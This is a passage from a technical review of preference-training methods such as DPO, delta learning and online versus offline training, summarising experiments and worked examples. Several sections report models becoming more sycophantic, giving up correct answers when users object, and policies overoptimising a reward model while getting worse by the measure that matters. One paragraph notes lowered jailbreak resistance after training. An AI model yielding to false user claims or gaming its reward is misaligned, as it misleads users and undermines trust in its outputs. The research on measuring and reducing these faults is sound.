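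Suppose a model can only agree with a mistaken user or correct them. The target model agrees 60% of the time, the model that writes the chosen responses 10%, and the model that writes the rejected ones 30%. With $\beta = 1$, the formula lowers the target's rate to about 28%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rate falls to about two in a million. If both outside models agree with the user 30% of the time, the ratio is one and the target stays at 60%, however much better the chosen responses are in other ways. If the 10% and 30% are swapped, the target's rate rises to 85% at $\beta = 1$. So by this formula, other models' responses can correct a fault without any responses from the target model, as long as the fault is more common among the rejected responses than the chosen ones.

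### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger model

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a list of $d$ numbers. Inputs $x$ are random vectors from a standard normal distribution, and a model $\theta$ outputs "yes" whenever $\langle\theta,x\rangle \ge 0$. One model, $\theta^*$, classifies every input correctly. Any other model's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$, falling linearly from 100% at 0° to 50% at 90°.

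Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, supply the chosen and rejected answers, and $\theta_c$ is the more accurate. Training makes the target $\theta_0$ more likely to give $\theta_c$'s answer and less likely to give $\theta_r$'s, using a simplified loss without DPO's shrinking weight. When the teachers agree on an input, the two pushes cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the target moves in the direction

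$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|} = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,\theta^* + (e_c - e_r)$$

where $\alpha$ is the cosine of a teacher's angle to $\theta^*$ and $e$, its error, is the part of the normalised teacher at right angles to $\theta^*$. The first term points towards the perfect model whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, however poor both are. Any error that the two teachers share drops out of the second term.

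The remaining error is harmful if it points the same way as the target's own error, $e_0$. A small step in the direction $v$ improves the target exactly when

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r\rangle > 0$$

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If the teachers' errors are random, the last term is therefore close to zero and the condition usually holds. For a target that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs meet the condition when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

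The improvement can be tiny, though. If all the errors in that example are exactly perpendicular and the target follows $v$ precisely, the target's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. If training continues, accuracy falls towards 57%, which is worse than either teacher. As with the bold headings, the direction is right at first but does harm when followed too far. The theorem avoids this by fixing the number of training steps in advance.

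### Whether models make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be random. Some evidence suggests that these errors overlap. If they do, another model's bad response may contain the target model's own mistake in different words, which is another argument for using other models' responses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. With four options and independent, evenly spread errors, this would happen a third of the time. The paper reports substantially higher agreement for accurate models and for models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a different measure, which corrects for chance agreement and accounts for the probabilities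 models give to their answers. It also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

The theorem's condition shows when such overlap would help. If the errors of the same three models, 80%, 70% and 60% accurate, all pointed in the same direction, the weaker teacher would have more of the shared error, so the update would push the target directly away from that error. The target's accuracy could reach 100%, although too much training would bring it back down towards 85%. But if only the chosen teacher shares the target's error, the update becomes harmful once the cosine between their errors exceeds about 0.25.

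The measurements don't show which of these cases is more common. A weaker model makes more mistakes, which favours the helpful case. But a capable target's mistakes tend to resemble those of other capable models, and developers usually take the chosen responses from the more capable of the two teachers. As an invented example, suppose that on the questions the target gets wrong, the chosen teacher is wrong 30% of the time and gives the target's answer in 60% of those cases, while the rejected teacher is wrong 50% of the time and gives the target's answer in 40% of those cases. The target's mistake would then appear in 18% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, leaving almost no contrast to learn from. Correlated errors therefore do not by themselves make another model's mistakes a good substitute for the target's own.

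### Later tests of the contrast

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes using delta learning in a full training pipeline. The data consisted of 200,000 pairs, each with a chosen response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, both with written-out reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 70.3 across benchmarks before training on this data. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered its average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Because Qwen3-32B scores 83.2 on the same benchmarks, this shows the value of contrast but not that a model can learn from weaker ones. After DPO, scores in mathematics and code rose, but the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

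For the version that answers without long reasoning, the Olmo team also wanted pairs ranked by a GPT judge. Their first attempt drew mostly on strong models and did worse than an older dataset. They suspected that the chosen and rejected responses were too similar in quality, so they made the rejected ones worse.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from such pairs in mathematics. Pairs from a 7-billion and a 3-billion-parameter model, with no check on the answers, improved an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model about as much as pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 with verified answers. They then took all the responses from one smaller model and varied which were correct. The target's average rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when the chosen solution was right and the rejected one wrong. It also rose, by less, when both were right, when both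 were wrong, and even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. Correcting wrong answers therefore explains only part of the gain. Lee and colleagues credit the quality of the reasoning steps, but training a model to prefer wrong solutions over right ones seems unlikely to improve its reasoning. Some of the gain may come from the training itself, regardless of which solution in each pair is preferred.

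Contrasts between other pairs of models have failed to help. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search model's responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of questions that take several steps to answer. The paper suggests this happened because the two search models had trained on tasks of different difficulty and so differed in more than general ability.

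Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) challenge this view most directly in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a preference dataset with responses from many models, ranked by an LLM judge, and regenerated the responses using one fixed pair of models at a time. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's score by 4.80 points on average, while training on the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14.

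Their explanation is that a fixed pair of models also differs in style. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have some feature, such as a bulleted list. The feature alone then identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the chosen model uses lists 80% of the time and the rejected model 30%, lists alone are enough to tell chosen from rejected responses 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce this figure, and the target model can lower its loss by learning to write lists. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier using only the formatting of responses to grade-school mathematics problems. It scored 83% at separating chosen from rejected responses for one pair of models and 100% for another, where chance is 50%.

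They also drew responses from nine models without a judge. This beat the single pairs for three of four targets but remained well below the judged data. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because they did not remove the style differences and train again. It is also unclear why single pairs matched judged data in Geng and colleagues' experiments, which used different targets, teachers and prompts.

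### What happens to one particular error

Nearly all of these benchmarks measure general ability, and a model can gain several points on them while keeping a fault or acquiring a new one. For example, the best Tülu run's average on six safety tests fell from 93.2 to 85.5. The model still refused openly unsafe requests, but its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) dropped from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that the model that wrote the chosen responses is easier to jailbreak than the one that wrote the rejected ones. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered the average, to 87.3, so the training prompts may be part of the cause.

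Blank and colleagues tested a fault close to that of the agreeable model. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their experiments could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time before DPO and 31.6% afterwards. To find out why, they trained the pre-DPO version on pairs from different teachers and measured how often the teachers themselves switched to a wrong answer.

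| Chosen model (own rate) | Rejected model (own rate) | Target's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |

*How often models gave up a correct answer. The target's rate before DPO was 12.5%.*

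Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the target's rate. This broadly fits Pan and colleagues' formula, in which the same kind of ratio sets the direction of change. But the ratio did not always predict whether the fault would grow or shrink. Preferring Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-4B nearly doubled the target's rate, although Qwen3-14B had the fault slightly less often. In the OLMo 2 family, the larger model had the fault much less often than the smaller one, but preferring it barely changed the target's rate.

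Reading the pairs would not have revealed the problem. In the full Olmo dataset of about 260,000 pairs, Blank and colleagues found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model gave up a right answer. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. The pairs seemed to teach the model to resist false claims, yet it became more likely to give in. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not help.

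Data that look equally good on general benchmarks can therefore have opposite effects on a particular error. The official Tülu 3 data, which delta learning had matched on average, reduced the rate at which Tülu-3-8B-SFT gave in from 11.4% to 7.0%. Pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B on the same prompts raised it to 27.0%.

The second row of the table is the best evidence that other models' responses can remove a target's own error, since the rate fell from 12.5% to 0.6% with no responses from the target in the training data. But this training taught the target to prefer a much weaker model, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. Much of that drop came from answers that the scoring program could not read. Training the target to prefer a small Llama model to a larger one lowered MMLU accuracy only to 53.8% and cut the error rate to 5.1%. Neither set of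 pairs helped much with the hardest challenges, in which the user insisted on a specific wrong option. The target gave in to these 97.5% of the time before training, 96.2% after the Llama pairs and 81.7% after the reversed Qwen pairs.

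## The case that it depends on the model, the task and the stage of training

Researchers who have directly compared training data from different sources have found that no source is always best, but they disagree about what determines the best source. Tajwar and colleagues point to the reference policy, *SIMPLEMIX* points to the task, and Sun and colleagues point to the stage of training. All three mostly measure overall quality, so they show which data improve a model in general, but only indirectly whether it stops making a particular mistake.

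### How likely the best responses are

By 2024, published results on preference training conflicted. Some teams had found reinforcement learning on fresh samples essential, while others did well with offline DPO or even supervised fine-tuning alone. To explain this, Tajwar and colleagues sorted training methods by whether they sample new responses from the current policy and whether they have a negative gradient, meaning that they actively push down the log-probability of some responses. DPO has a negative gradient, but fine-tuning on chosen responses does not. Reinforcement learning usually has one too, because developers subtract the average reward, which makes training push down any sample that scores below average.

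Tajwar and colleagues argue that both properties help most when the reference policy rarely gives the best responses, because training then has to move probability a long way. If the reference policy already gives good responses often, simpler methods should do about as well.

The first test used a toy problem, in which a tiny language model wrote ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and received the average of the tokens' rewards. The reward was highest for token 20 in one version and for token 70 in the other. The starting policy favoured low-numbered tokens and produced token 70 about an eighth as often as token 20, so a response of ten 70s was about a billion times less likely than one of ten 20s. Training on samples from older versions of the policy slowed learning in both versions of the problem, but much more when the best token was 70.

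They then trained language models to write shorter responses. The reference policy typically wrote about 203 tokens, so it was very unlikely to produce the best possible response, an empty one. In a harder version, they truncated 95% of the responses in the preference data to short random lengths, so the data no longer resembled the reference policy's output.

| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Reward in toy problem (best token 70) | Final length, ordinary data | Final length, shortened data |
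|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| On-policy RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

*The highest possible reward is 1, and shorter responses are better. RWR (reward-weighted regression) trains on the policy's own samples, with more weight on those that score well. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.*

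On-policy DPO or IPO came first or tied for first in every test, but fresh samples alone were not enough. With ordinary data, offline DPO shortened responses to a single token, while PPO and RWR responses stayed much longer on average and varied widely between runs. When the reward instead favoured responses of 203 tokens, a length the reference policy already produced, all the methods did about equally well.

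The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that uses a reward model in place of human judges. A 1.4-billion-parameter model earned higher rewards when its training samples were more recent. But in both the toy problem and AlpacaFarm, the offline data came from the reference policy, so these experiments compare a model's fresh responses with its own older ones. They are weak evidence about responses from other models.

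Tajwar and colleagues used other models' responses in an experiment on UltraFeedback, but compared only offline methods there. DPO made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, whereas on AlpacaFarm both became less likely. They suggest that responses from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, differ enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to raise the probability of one and lower that of the other. If so, pairs from other models could have an advantage over two similar samples from the target model. But the two runs also differed in model size and starting point, so the cause is uncertain.

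### Mode-seeking and mode-covering training

Tajwar and colleagues explain the advantage of fresh samples and negative gradients using two measures of how far the current policy $p$ is from the target policy $q$. The forward KL divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, is large when $p$ rarely gives a response that $q$ gives often. Minimising it spreads probability over all the good responses, which is called mode-covering. The reverse KL divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, is large when $p$ often gives responses that $q$ rarely gives. Training can reduce it by moving probability from those responses to a few good ones, which is called mode-seeking. Fine-tuning on selected good responses minimises a forward KL, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL.

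If each response has its own logit, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logit of response $y$ by

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,\big(q(y)-p(y)\big) \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\, p(y)\Big[\log\tfrac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\Big]$$

Suppose a user writes that 7 times 8 is 54. The model agrees 60% of the time, briefly corrects the user 35% of the time, and corrects them with a worked explanation 5% of the time. The training targets are 2%, 49% and 49%. The last two columns show the result of one step with $\eta = 1$.

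| Response | Before | Target | After a forward step | After a reverse step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 60% | 2% | 41.2% | 22.3% |
| Brief correction | 35% | 49% | 49.3% | 71.7% |
| Worked correction | 5% | 49% | 9.5% | 5.9% |

The reverse step takes twice as much probability away from agreement, but moves nearly all of it to the correction the model was already most likely to give. With enough steps, both methods would reach the target here. Developers usually stop training well before that point, so the faster start matters.

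The reverse formula multiplies the whole change by $p(y)$, so it barely changes the logit of a response the model almost never gives. If the model agreed 99.8% of the time and gave each correction 0.1% of the time, the forward step would raise each correction's logit by 0.49 and the reverse step by only 0.01. Fresh sampling has the same limit, since a model cannot learn from corrections it never samples. Fresh samples can therefore help with unlikely responses only if the model can reach those responses gradually. The model could do so in the toy problem because about one token in twenty fell within ten places of token 70, so many ten-token responses contained at least one token that earned a substantial reward.

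The proof for DPO is weaker than the one for reinforcement learning. Tajwar and colleagues show that for any chosen response, there is some rejected response for which pushing the chosen one up and the rejected one down widens the gap between them at least as much as only pushing the chosen one up. They do not show that a given dataset will contain such rejected responses, whoever wrote them.

### Mathematics and creative writing

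*SIMPLEMIX* describes experiments that kept the training method fixed and changed only the source of the responses. The outside pairs of responses came from UltraFeedback. For the model's own pairs, the starting model answered the same 60,000 prompts several times, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model picked the best and worst answer to each. The same reward model labelled the outside pairs.

The paper measures win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4-turbo. A correction removes much of the advantage of longer answers. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own responses rather than outside responses gave a win rate 7.02 points higher in coding and 5.72 points higher in mathematics, but 2.85 points lower in creative writing and 3.29 points lower in personal recommendations. Differences in answer length did not explain the pattern.

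The differences on open-ended tasks could easily be noise. *SIMPLEMIX* divides AlpacaEval's 805 prompts into 16 categories, averaging about 50 each, so a difference of three percentage points amounts to one or two wins. The paper began with the hypothesis that the two sources would perform about equally on such tasks, and these results hardly rule that out.

The evidence for mixing the two sources is better. The paper tested an equal mixture on two models and two preference datasets, keeping the total number of pairs the same.

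| Model and dataset | Before training | Outside responses | Own responses | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |

*Win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length.*

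The mixture beat the better single source by 1.5 to 5.9 points. It also beat Song and colleagues' method, which uses the model's own samples only for the KL penalty. The abstract of *SIMPLEMIX* gives an average gain of 6.03 points over the single sources, but this matches only the Tülu results, and the average gain for Llama is about 3.0.

Outside responses may help by adding variety that a model cannot easily produce itself. When Llama sampled its own training responses more randomly, its win rate after training fell slightly, from 26.9% to 26.2%. Asking it for responses unlike its previous ones lowered the win rate to 21.4%, below its level before training. The reward model scored these more varied responses lower, so any benefit from variety came with lower quality.

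The paper also tested ways to choose outside pairs. Keeping the pairs with the highest total reward usually worked better than keeping those most probable under the target model or those with the largest difference in reward. For outside data, the quality of the responses therefore seemed to matter more than their similarity to the target's own writing.

### Models at different stages

Sun and colleagues found much larger differences between models. They trained three models for two rounds of DPO, using either UltraFeedback pairs or pairs of the model's own fresh responses in each round. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs. The table shows how much each kind of data changed the AlpacaEval win rate from each starting point. Its last column gives the share of comparisons in which PairRM ranked the model's own response above an outside one before that round of training.

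| Starting point | Win rate | Change with outside pairs | Change with own pairs | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| after a round on outside pairs | 27.7% | +0.1 | +12.8 | 66% |
| after a round on own pairs | 34.0% | +2.3 | +10.5 | 69% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| after a round on outside pairs | 20.8% | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
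| after a round on own pairs | 13.7% | +8.5 | +5.5 | 58% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |
| after a round on outside pairs | 6.0% | +0.5 | −1.1 | 25% |
| after a round on own pairs | 4.2% | +1.5 | +1.3 | 23% |

In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own pairs as from outside ones, while Zephyr gained only 0.44 times as much. After a round on outside pairs, Zephyr gained about four times as much from its own pairs as from outside ones. Zephyr reached 33.3% when it trained on outside pairs first and then its own, but only 22.2% in the reverse order.

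Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. In the preference injection stage, the model has learned little about what the judge prefers, and varied responses help it learn more. In the preference fine-tuning stage, it has already learned roughly what the judge prefers and benefits more from high-quality responses. On this account, Llama was in the second stage from the start because it had already been through RLHF. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, moved into the second stage after a round of training on outside pairs, but Phi-2 never reached it.

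To separate the effects of variety and quality from that of authorship, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs written entirely by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4-turbo preferred these responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones 58.8% of the time, but the two responses in each pair were more alike. (They call this low diversity, but they measure the difference in log-probability within a pair, which is closer to contrast.) In the first round, the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own pairs did and far less than UltraFeedback did. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback pairs. The shift between rounds can therefore occur without the model writing its own data. Authorship may still have made some difference, since Zephyr's own pairs added 12.5 points in the second round.

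They also use the last column of the table to test which stage a model is in. For each of 2,000 prompts, PairRM compares two of the model's own responses with two outside ones, making four comparisons. If the model's own responses win more than half of all comparisons, the model is in the fine-tuning stage and should train on them. The test takes about 3.2% as much compute as one pass through the training data.

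This rule picks the better source in eight of the nine rows. It fails for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs, where PairRM preferred Zephyr's responses but outside pairs helped more. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which won 46% of the time in a separate comparison with UltraFeedback's. If that is right, PairRM misjudged them, and the rule's reliability depends on the preference model it uses. The rule worked from all six starting points in further DPO experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. It also fitted most results with another preference loss, SLiC-HF, but in one case it picked Llama's own pairs and the win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

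The theory behind the test rests on an ideal distribution of text, $\pi_G$, which reproduces the judge's preferences:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log\pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

Sun and colleagues prove that each judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model has exactly one such distribution. They also match every policy to a reward for which it would be optimal, to show that DPO and RLHF have the same goal. In a third theorem, they state that only infinite preference data can lead to the optimal policy. Their proof supports the slightly weaker claim that finite data cannot guarantee the optimal policy, because preferences between responses outside the data remain open.

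From this they argue that training data should come from whichever source is closer to $\pi_G$, and they measure closeness by how often a source ranks two responses in the same order as the judge. If each source assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other's, this measure equals the share of comparisons that its responses win. But two distributions can rank responses identically and still be far apart. For example, a model that gives two responses 60% and 40% of the time ranks them the same way as one that gives them 90% and 10% of the time. The theorems also don't show that training on the closer source improves a model more, or that training has two stages; only the experiments support those claims.

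### Whether one cause explains all three

These dependencies could all arise because a model can learn from its own responses only if some of them are good. Suppose it gives a good response with probability $g$ and the judge can tell good from bad. Two samples then make a useful pair, one good and one bad, with probability $2g(1-g)$. A model that corrects a mistaken user 40% of the time would produce such a pair on 48% of prompts. A model that does so 0.1% of the time would produce a pair on only 0.2% of prompts, and would need good responses from another source.

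Sun and colleagues' DPO results fit this well. Across the 15 starting points from their five models, a model's own pairs worked better whenever its win rate was above 20%, and outside pairs worked better whenever it was below 14%. No starting point fell in between. This rule also covers the case that the PairRM test got wrong, although fitting a rule to known results is easier than predicting them.

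Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples helped most when the best responses were unlikely. This seems to suggest the opposite, but they were comparing fresh samples with older ones. If good responses are common, both sets contain plenty of them. If they are rare but the model can still produce them, fresh samples contain more of them as the policy improves, while the old samples stay the same. The results for mathematics and code may fit too, because a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, which gives a clear contrast between right and wrong answers.

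However, good responses alone do not explain all the results. The Llama pairs contained better responses than UltraFeedback did, yet they helped Zephyr much less in the first round. A model may need an informative difference between good and bad responses, as Geng and colleagues argue. That could also explain the weaker results in creative writing, if two poems by the same model tend to be about equally good. The mixture's success also suggests that each source provides something the other lacks, even when both work about equally well alone.

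The results for two closely related Llama models are harder to reconcile. Llama-3-8B-Instruct in Sun and colleagues' experiments and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *SIMPLEMIX* started with almost the same win rate, 24.6% and 24.4%. Both trained on UltraFeedback prompts and gained similar amounts from outside pairs, 3.1 and 3.5 points. But training on their own pairs added 9.5 points for the first model and only 2.9 for the second. The two experiments labelled the pairs with different preference models and used different values of $\beta$, 0.01 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A smaller $\beta$ lets a model move further from its reference policy. Either difference could matter as much as the models themselves, so the first model's threefold advantage from its own pairs may hold only for that training set-up.

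## Why online training beats offline training on the same labels

Online training often has two advantages over offline training, because the policy trains on responses it has just written and someone supplies new labels for them. A stricter comparison gives both methods the same labelled pairs. Offline training fits the policy directly to these pairs, while online training uses them to fit a reward model, which then labels the policy's new responses. The reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from the original pairs, so one might expect the two methods to do equally well.

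Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that online training still did better than offline training. They tested whether this was because its data were more varied, higher in quality, closer to the model being trained or better timed. Their models were small by current standards, and later work has complicated some of their findings.

### Comparing the methods at equal distance from the start

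The experiments used four preference datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena. An 11-billion-parameter model was used in place of human judges, both to relabel every pair before training and to evaluate the trained policies afterwards. The policies had 770 million parameters, as did the preference models that labelled new responses in the online runs. Both methods used the IPO loss, which moves the difference $\log\rho_w - \log\rho_l$ towards a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$, whereas DPO always rewards a larger difference.

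Tang and colleagues compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, since a policy that has trained for longer has usually moved further. With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away. This is overoptimisation, in which the policy keeps improving by the measure used in training while getting worse by the measure that matters. At the same KL divergence, online training generally gave the higher win rate, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The team searched over learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for the offline runs but used one fixed setting for the online runs, so better tuning does not explain online training's advantage.

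Before any preference training, they had also fine-tuned the starting policy on both the preferred and rejected responses from every pair. The offline data therefore resembled what the starting policy would write, regardless of its source. So the gap probably did not arise simply because the responses came from other models. It more likely opened during training, as the policy moved away from the fixed responses.

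### Variety, quality and closeness

An online run trains on responses from thousands of successive versions of the policy, so its data may be more varied than a fixed dataset. Tang and colleagues trained a policy offline on the online run's pairs in shuffled order, which tests whether this variety explains the gap. On Chat Arena, the result came close to that of online training. On three other datasets, it was little better than offline training on the original data, so variety does not explain most of the gap.

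Shuffling the pairs slightly did not lower the win rate, which dropped only when many pairs were far out of order. The responses can come from a recent version of the policy, even if it is not the current one.

However, the effect of order depended on the loss and the size of the policy. When Tang and colleagues repeated the test with a loss that only fine-tunes on the better response in each pair and does not push the other one down, the shuffled data did about as well as online training. With IPO and policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled data also came much closer to the online result on two of the three datasets. Order may matter more when a loss pushes responses down, because a shuffled run can start with a late policy's rejected responses, which the early policy would almost never write. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect would then move probability towards whatever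 the policy already writes most often. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The shuffling result is also hard to explain with Kim and colleagues' theory, in which a model learns faster with on-policy training because each better policy generates a more informative batch. The shuffled dataset contains all of those batches, so under their assumptions, a learner that fits all the pairs together should benefit from them in any order. The theory explains why it helps to collect responses from an improving policy, but not why a small network should need to see them in sequence.

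Tang and colleagues next tested whether response quality explained the gap. They had the final policy from an online run, which had a high win rate, write both responses in every pair. The 11-billion-parameter judge labelled the pairs, and a fresh copy of the starting model trained on them offline improved only slightly. In theory, the policy that minimises the IPO loss should be better than the policy that wrote the data, but the theory assumes that the policy that wrote the data gives every possible response some real probability. A highly trained policy almost never writes the mediocre responses that the starting policy produces, so the pairs contain little information about them. Geng and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on pairs in which even the rejected response was much better than the target model's own responses.

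To test closeness, Tang and colleagues varied which versions of the policy wrote each pair.

| Who wrote the two responses | Close to the starting policy | Large difference in quality | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both | No | Among the best |
| Starting policy and the policy after 800 steps | One | Yes | About as good as the original |
| Policies after 800 and 4,000 steps | Neither | Yes | Clearly worse |
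| Policy after 4,000 steps, both responses | Neither | No | Clearly worse |

A large difference in quality did not help when neither response was close to the starting policy. One close response in each pair was enough to bring the result back up. This supports using mixed pairs, such as one response from the target model and one from a better model. It also fits the shuffling result, since closeness to the current policy matters at each step, and the policy changes during training.

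### Better at ranking, worse at writing

A policy trained on preference pairs can also rank two responses to a prompt. The response whose log-probability has risen more, or fallen less, since training began ranks higher. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs in the original dataset correctly, while online policies ranked slightly less than half correctly. Yet the online policies wrote better responses. Across the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate.

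This can happen with the IPO loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target for $\log\rho_w - \log\rho_l$ is 5. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected response by 15, the difference is 5 and the loss on that pair is zero. The policy ranks the pair correctly, but it is about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen response than before. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, and the loss does not ensure that those responses are good. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the chosen responses in the dataset became less likely during training, and the drop was largest in the offline runs.

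If online training makes a bad response more likely, the policy soon samples that response, and the preference model can mark it as rejected. The policy never becomes good at ranking a fixed set of pairs, because each update changes the pairs that come next. Even the online policies ranked pairs of their own responses no better than chance, so the preference model's labels gave them information that their own probabilities did not contain.

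### When the reward model falls behind

Online training removes the mismatch between the policy and the responses it trains on, but not the mismatch Guo and colleagues pointed out between the reward model and the responses it has to score. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model became less accurate during the online run, though it still ranked the new responses more accurately than either kind of policy did. Tang and colleagues suggest that this decline partly explains why online training eventually overoptimises.

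*Llama 2* (2023), the report on an earlier family of open models, describes collecting human preferences in weekly batches. Before each new round of training, annotators compared responses from the latest chat models, to keep the reward model accurate on them. The team also kept public datasets of other models' responses in the mix and saw no harm from them. But when the team fine-tuned each version only on the best samples from the one just before it, the third version got worse at writing rhyming poems. The team says that adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this, but gives no figures.

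*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) has more detailed measurements. It describes 15 versions of a social chatbot built on Llama 3.1. The developers retrained the chatbot's reward models as new batches of preferences arrived.

| Reward model's latest training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
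| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

*Share of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly. Chance is 50%.*

The reward model's accuracy was 72% to 75% on batches in its training data and 56% to 62% on later ones. In a separate set of interactive chats, accuracy on later batches was 50% to 55%. The new responses may not fully explain the gap, since users' prompts also change over time and a reward model tends to do better on any batch it has trained on. But retraining restored accuracy on new batches without lowering it on old ones.

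The reward model trained on user conversations scored responses from the chatbot's twelfth version higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. A reward model trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. When real users tried the new version, a measure of how much they used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% from their own reward model as a warning sign.

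They also tested whether the age of the training conversations matters, which single-prompt experiments leave out. Their reinforcement learning starts from unfinished conversations in which an earlier version of the chatbot wrote some of the turns. They trained the same model on conversations with either the latest version or older ones, and in both cases the model being trained wrote the next response itself. Using recent conversations increased the same usage measure by 10.6% compared with using older ones. This resembles DAgger, in which the learner needs examples from the situations it gets itself into. However, usage is a poor measure of whether a chatbot makes fewer mistakes, since people may well enjoy talking to one that agrees with them.

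### Correcting the reward model with and without new labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reuses old human labels because new ones are expensive. The paper first shows that more labels of the same kind cannot solve the problem. If a reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly, it has to make errors somewhere. Fitting it to the starting policy's responses keeps errors small on those responses but allows larger errors on the ones the policy will write later.

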